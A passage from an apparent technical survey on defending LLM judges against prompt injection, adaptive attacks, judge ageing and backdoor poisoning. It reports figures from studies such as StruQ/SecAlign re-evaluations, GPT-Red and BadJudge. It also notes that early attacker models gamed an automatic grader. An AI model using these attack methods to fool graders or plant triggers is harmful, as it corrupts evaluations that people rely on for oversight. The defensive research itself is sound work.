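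Adding a filter to a judge also causes more good work to be rejected. If the filter and the judge each wrongly reject 5% of good items, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The loss would be much larger with RobustJudge's LLM detector, which lets through two-thirds of honest answers. If it screened answers for a judge that accepts 90% of good ones, and their mistakes were independent, only about 60% of good answers would be accepted.

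Combining defences can also create new errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards for chat models. When each was used separately, 60% of the harmless test prompts were refused by at least one of them. All seven combined into one system refused 83%, because the safeguards affected each other.

An operator therefore can't work out how well combined defences perform from the published rates for each one. The operator has to test the combined system on one set of attacks and one set of honest submissions, then count how many attacks get past every layer and how much good work at least one layer rejects.

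## Whether hardening lasts against adaptive attackers, new models and poisoned data

A defended judge that resists current attacks in testing may still fail once attackers have studied the defence or developers have replaced the models it grades. It may also fail if someone has already tampered with its training data.

The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from general-purpose models that read untrusted text, such as emails and web pages. These models are not judges, but developers have trained them to resist prompt injection in similar ways, and several teams have tried hard to break their defences.

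### Why old attacks are a poor test

A collection of known attacks records what worked on earlier models, and developers may have trained the defended model on it. Let $s(a, J)$ be the share of items on which attack $a$ succeeds against the defended judge $J$. A test with a fixed collection $A$ usually measures the average success, while an attacker cares about the best attack in $B$, the set of all the attacks they can find with the time and computing they have:

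$$\text{fixed test} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(a, J) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive attacker} = \max_{a \in B} s(a, J)$$

The average can be close to zero while the maximum is close to 1. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

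An adaptive attacker also learns from each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the attacker proposes attacks, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to propose better ones. The attacker can be a person, a search program or a model in training.

A fair test therefore needs new attacks on the finished system. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker against each defended model. The repeated searches in AdvJudge-Zero and the co-trained attacker in SafeReview came closer to such a test, but neither experiment trained a new attacker against the final judge.

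Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, add two requirements. The test should cover many tasks and injected instructions, because a model can learn to resist one particular instruction. It should also use questions with known answers to check that the model can still do its ordinary work. For a judge, this means measuring the TPR as well as the FPR. Some newer evaluations are much broader than the early ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for example, tests against held-out attack families and six adaptive attacks.

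### How StruQ and SecAlign train a model

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise some product reviews, and one review contains an instruction to write something else. StruQ separates the user's request from the reviews with reserved markers and removes any such markers from the reviews. It then uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on examples with and without injected instructions, where the correct output always answers the user's request. RobustJudge tested an adaptation of StruQ's formatting and filter without this training.

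SecAlign uses DPO instead. For the same input, the preferred response answers the user's request and the rejected response obeys the injected instruction. SafeReview's training pairs have much the same form.

The comparison with judges is imperfect because an attacker usually wants a general-purpose model to abandon the user's task, but wants a judge to keep judging and reach a different verdict. Neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains against subtle manipulation such as a confident tone. Success with these methods would therefore be weak evidence about resistance to such manipulation, while failure would be more informative because injected instructions are among the most obvious attacks.

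### The re-evaluations of May 2025

In the original evaluations, mathematically optimised attacks succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. According to Jia and colleagues, these figures came mainly from tests of a single injected instruction, which told the model to print one fixed word. They repeated the test with varied instructions on seven language tasks, such as spam detection, and on multiple-choice knowledge questions. They also designed a version of the attack around the defences' reserved markers.

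All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The attack columns measure how well the model carried out the injected task.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Test set | Ordinary ability | Existing optimised attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Language tasks | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | Language tasks | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Language tasks | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Undefended | Knowledge questions | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
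| StruQ | Knowledge questions | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Knowledge questions | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

StruQ gave no protection against the adapted attack, while SecAlign still gave some, especially on the language tasks. The attack figures come from only 50 and 25 cases, but they differ from the original claims by far too much to be chance.

Both defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The original evaluations did not reveal this because they compared the defended and undefended models with an older OpenAI model, and both did similarly well against it. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with undefended Llama, the StruQ model's answers won 21.6% of the time and the SecAlign model's won 36.4%, whereas an equally good model would win about 50%.

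An attack designed around a defence isn't always stronger. An adapted version of a handwritten attack did slightly worse than the original against SecAlign, perhaps because it was about twice as long. If a developer tries one adapted attack and it fails, that is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

The other re-evaluation, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025), lets the tester use the copies of a model that developers usually save during training, which most attackers can't access. The early copies are still easy to fool, so the audit finds an attack on one of them, uses it as the starting point for an attack on the next, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model.

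Across three models, this audit raised attack success to as much as 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign. A standard attack on the finished SecAlign version of Llama succeeded only 6% of the time, and giving it as much computing as the audit barely helped. The standard attack had missed weaknesses that the audit found.

An attacker without the saved copies can exploit the same weaknesses. Yang and colleagues approximated the copies by blending the published weights of the original and defended models, and their attack succeeded in 90% of 20 cases. One attack string also worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with an improved version of the defence. Strings developed on unrelated Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it, so sharing a model family and a training method seems to increase the risk.

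Anyone who fine-tunes a judge can keep the same saved copies. Yang and colleagues say their audit takes about as many resources as a standard evaluation, and they suggest adding the attacks it finds to the training data. A developer could run the audit before each release. It is more urgent when the weights of both the original and the hardened judge are published, because attackers can then approximate the audit themselves.

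### The same defence against stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% under adaptive attack.

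External defences and prompts did no better. Sandwich prompting, which had also failed in RobustJudge, kept attack success as low as 1% on the fixed test, but an adaptive search raised it above 95%. The same search beat three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. MELON runs the model twice with different requests and looks for suspicious similarities between the runs. Attackers who didn't know about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who did succeeded 95% of the time by making the model behave differently in the two runs. Grading an answer against a true and a false reference also relies on comparing two runs, so that method needs an adaptive test too.

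People were still the strongest attackers. On a subset of scenarios, participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants found a successful attack every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Automated attackers have improved since. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning on just 100 examples and tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 benchmarks. The attacker succeeded 87% of the time on the first attempt and essentially always within ten. Three older search methods averaged 11%, 16% and 21% on the first attempt against the same model, so its apparent robustness depended almost entirely on the attack method. A judge therefore needs retesting whenever a much stronger attack method appears, even if the judge hasn't changed.

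Hardening can fail against new kinds of attack as well as stronger ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign stopped every immediate injection in a test where the undefended model had followed 18.7% of them. But 11.8% of delayed injections, which the training had not covered, still worked. A delayed injection stays in the conversation history until a later, harmless message from the user triggers it. A judge that grades many submissions in one conversation could have the same weakness. Starting a new conversation for each submission should remove it with little downside.

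### JATMO: a model that knows only one task

Most LLM judges start from a model that has learned to follow all kinds of instructions. JATMO, short for "Jack of All Trades, Master of One", instead starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and fine-tunes it on a single task. Because the model has never learned to follow instructions, it should treat an injected one as more text to process. This suits judges, which also do a single task.

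In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025), Suri and McCrae trained three small models this way to summarise product reviews, using 1,500 examples. They attacked each model with 72 prompts meant to add a word to the summary and 72 meant to make the model reveal the date. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions, on the same data.

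| Model | Overlap with reference summaries | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, JATMO | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, JATMO | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, JATMO | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

JATMO greatly reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn some tendency to follow instructions from web pages in their training data, such as tutorials and programming advice. Mixed languages and references to code were especially effective at diverting the models from their task.

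They also conclude that better summarisers are easier to hijack. That would be a problem for judges, which need to be both accurate and robust, but four models are too few to establish it. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, which probably inflates its overlap score. The attack success rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve, because the prompts combined prepared phrases and were not adapted to each model's responses.

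A JATMO-style judge would be worth testing on accept-or-reject tasks because it might resist injected commands better than a judge such as Master-RM, which started from an instruction-following model. There is less reason to expect it to resist an empty response or a false claim of correctness, since neither attack relies on the judge following instructions.

### GPT-Red: training attackers and defenders together

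Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed but training on new attacks at every step made the classifiers robust to the kinds of attack used. The best evidence that this can work for language models comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model alongside a varied group of defenders, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

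In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching files or writing code. The attacker may edit one piece of untrusted text that the defender will read, and can try several versions on the defender before submitting one. If the final attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, the attacker earns nothing. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

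Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test how much the learning attacker contributed. They trained defenders against a learning attacker, a frozen one, and a frozen one that could test its attacks on the defender before submitting them. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. This is better evidence for using a learning attacker than SafeReview's comparison provides, although training the attacker requires extra computing.

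An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks, whereas one trained against several had to search for each defender's particular weaknesses. When the defenders weren't updated during training, the attacker did well against the model it had trained against but worse against others.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group and 89% in the best one. In a separate exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. Resistance to text that imitates the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training with such attackers, to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

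That last result is encouraging for judges that reason before deciding, because fake reasoning can distort their analysis. But the attacks targeted a general-purpose model, and in the hardest held-out groups a large minority still worked. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks.

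The test also falls short of the strictest standard because GPT-Red had not been trained against GPT-5.6. It trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red was still an adaptive attacker, since it could adjust each attack to GPT-5.6's responses during the exercise. But a new attacker trained against the finished model might do better, as *PISmith*'s did against Meta-SecAlign.

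OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, so it renews the hardening with each release. Developers could do the same for judges on tasks where a reference answer or a program's tests establish the right verdict. For essays and paper reviews, deciding whether an attack succeeded would itself require a judge, and the attacker could learn to fool that judge instead. Some of GPT-Red's early attackers similarly won by exploiting edge cases in the automatic grader.

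### When the models being judged improve

A judge can become less reliable without any attacker. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested how well a judge trained on one generation of models grades the next.

The judges saw a right and a wrong solution to an olympiad-style mathematics problem, both written by the same model. They scored a point only if they picked the right one in both orders, so guessing would earn about 25%. Singh and colleagues trained one set of judges on solutions from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B and another on solutions from newer, stronger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows accuracy on new problems for the recipe that combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO.

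| Judge's starting model | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Across all three recipes, judges trained on older solutions scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones. Untrained judges also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer solutions, and the average drop was almost the same for both groups. Newer models' solutions are probably harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are more plausible, so the drop doesn't show that the training has become outdated.

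The gain from retraining is a better measure of ageing. Judges trained on newer solutions scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on them than judges trained on older ones, averaging about 4 points. The gains were smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points, on a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The retrained judges also did nearly as well on older solutions as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better.

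Updating an existing judge through continued training worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues recommend this as a balanced way to adapt, but their detailed results on new problems are weaker than that suggests. With DPO, a new judge based on Llama gained 7.0 points on newer solutions, while an updated one gained 3.3. For Mistral 24B, the gains were 4.4 and 0.7 points, and for Ministral, updating gave no gain. The updates ran for only about 1,000 steps, so longer ones might do better.

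New questions caused larger drops in accuracy than new models. The Mistral judge trained on newer solutions with the combined recipe scored 81.3% when it graded fresh solutions to problems from its training set, but 71.1% on unfamiliar problems. Untrained judges did about equally well on both sets, so the difference comes from training. An operator who tests a judge only on familiar questions could overestimate its accuracy on new ones by about ten points.

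These figures measure accuracy on honest work, so they don't show whether resistance to attacks fades at the same rate. They do support retesting the judge on a fresh, labelled sample whenever the graded models or the questions change. A judge that supplies rewards needs more frequent checks, because the model it grades changes throughout training.

### When the judge's training data is poisoned

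Retraining is also risky, because someone may have tampered with the new data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that teach a judge to respond to a trigger, such as a rare string or a particular style. The judge behaves normally until the trigger appears. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a judge can be backdoored this way.

Researchers trained Mistral 7B to score responses from 1 to 5 and put a trigger in 10% of its 100,000 training examples. A second model, which stood in for the attacker's entry in a competition, had learned to include the trigger in every response. The poisoned judge then scored the second model's answers to 80 prompts. The table shows the results when the trigger was a rare string and the attacker had one of three levels of access to the judge's training data.

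| What the attacker controls | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Share given 5 out of 5 by poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of some examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and scores of some examples | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The lowest level of access represents someone who posts text online and hopes developers will collect it. The middle level represents a dishonest annotator, and the highest an insider or someone who publishes a poisoned model. An attacker with the highest level of access raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning 1% of the examples.

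An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the strongest attack in the table. On responses without the trigger, the clean judge matched GPT-4o-mini's score 42.5% of the time and the poisoned judge matched it 45% of the time. Tests with known attacks would probably miss it too, unless one happened to contain the trigger.

Tong and colleagues tried three remedies. One gave the judge five worked examples with reasons and asked it to reason in the same way. Another trained it further on clean data. The third, model merging, averaged the weights of two judges that started from the same model:

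$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Judge A scored responses and judge B compared pairs of them. Developers sometimes merge such judges to get one that can do both. Both judges were poisoned, but averaging their weights can still dilute the changes that link the trigger to a high score.

| Remedy, highest level of access | Average score with trigger | Share given 5 out of 5 | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini without trigger |
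|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Reasoning prompt | 4.65 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Further training | 2.79 | 6.25% | 35.0% |
| Merging | 1.62 | 0% | 53.8% |

The reasoning prompt did little, and self-critique may also do little against a backdoor, because the judge critiques its verdict using the same weights that contain the backdoor.

Merging was the best remedy and needs almost no computing, but it didn't work in every setting. Where the attacker had the least access, poisoning had raised the average score to 2.33. After merging, the score was 2.38, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini had fallen from 55% to 35%. The agreement figures are imprecise because they come from only 80 prompts, but a 20-point drop is hard to dismiss. An attacker who expects developers to merge judges might also design a backdoor that survives merging, so this defence, like any other, needs to be tested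 against adaptive attackers.

Separate detectors can also be poisoned. When Tong and colleagues put a trigger in 10% of the training data for a small safety filter, their attack's success rate at getting unsafe prompts past the filter rose from 45% to 83%. A filter in front of a judge doesn't help much against poisoning if both were trained on data from the same contaminated source.

The shelf-life results support frequent retraining on new responses, and GPT-Red's support regular training on new attacks. But every new batch gives an outsider another chance to plant a trigger, especially if developers collect the data from public submissions. Before replacing a judge, an operator could run the old and new versions side by side on real submissions and have a person examine any item whose score jumps. This would catch a new backdoor only if someone used it during the comparison, so the operator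 also needs to know where each batch came from and who labelled it.
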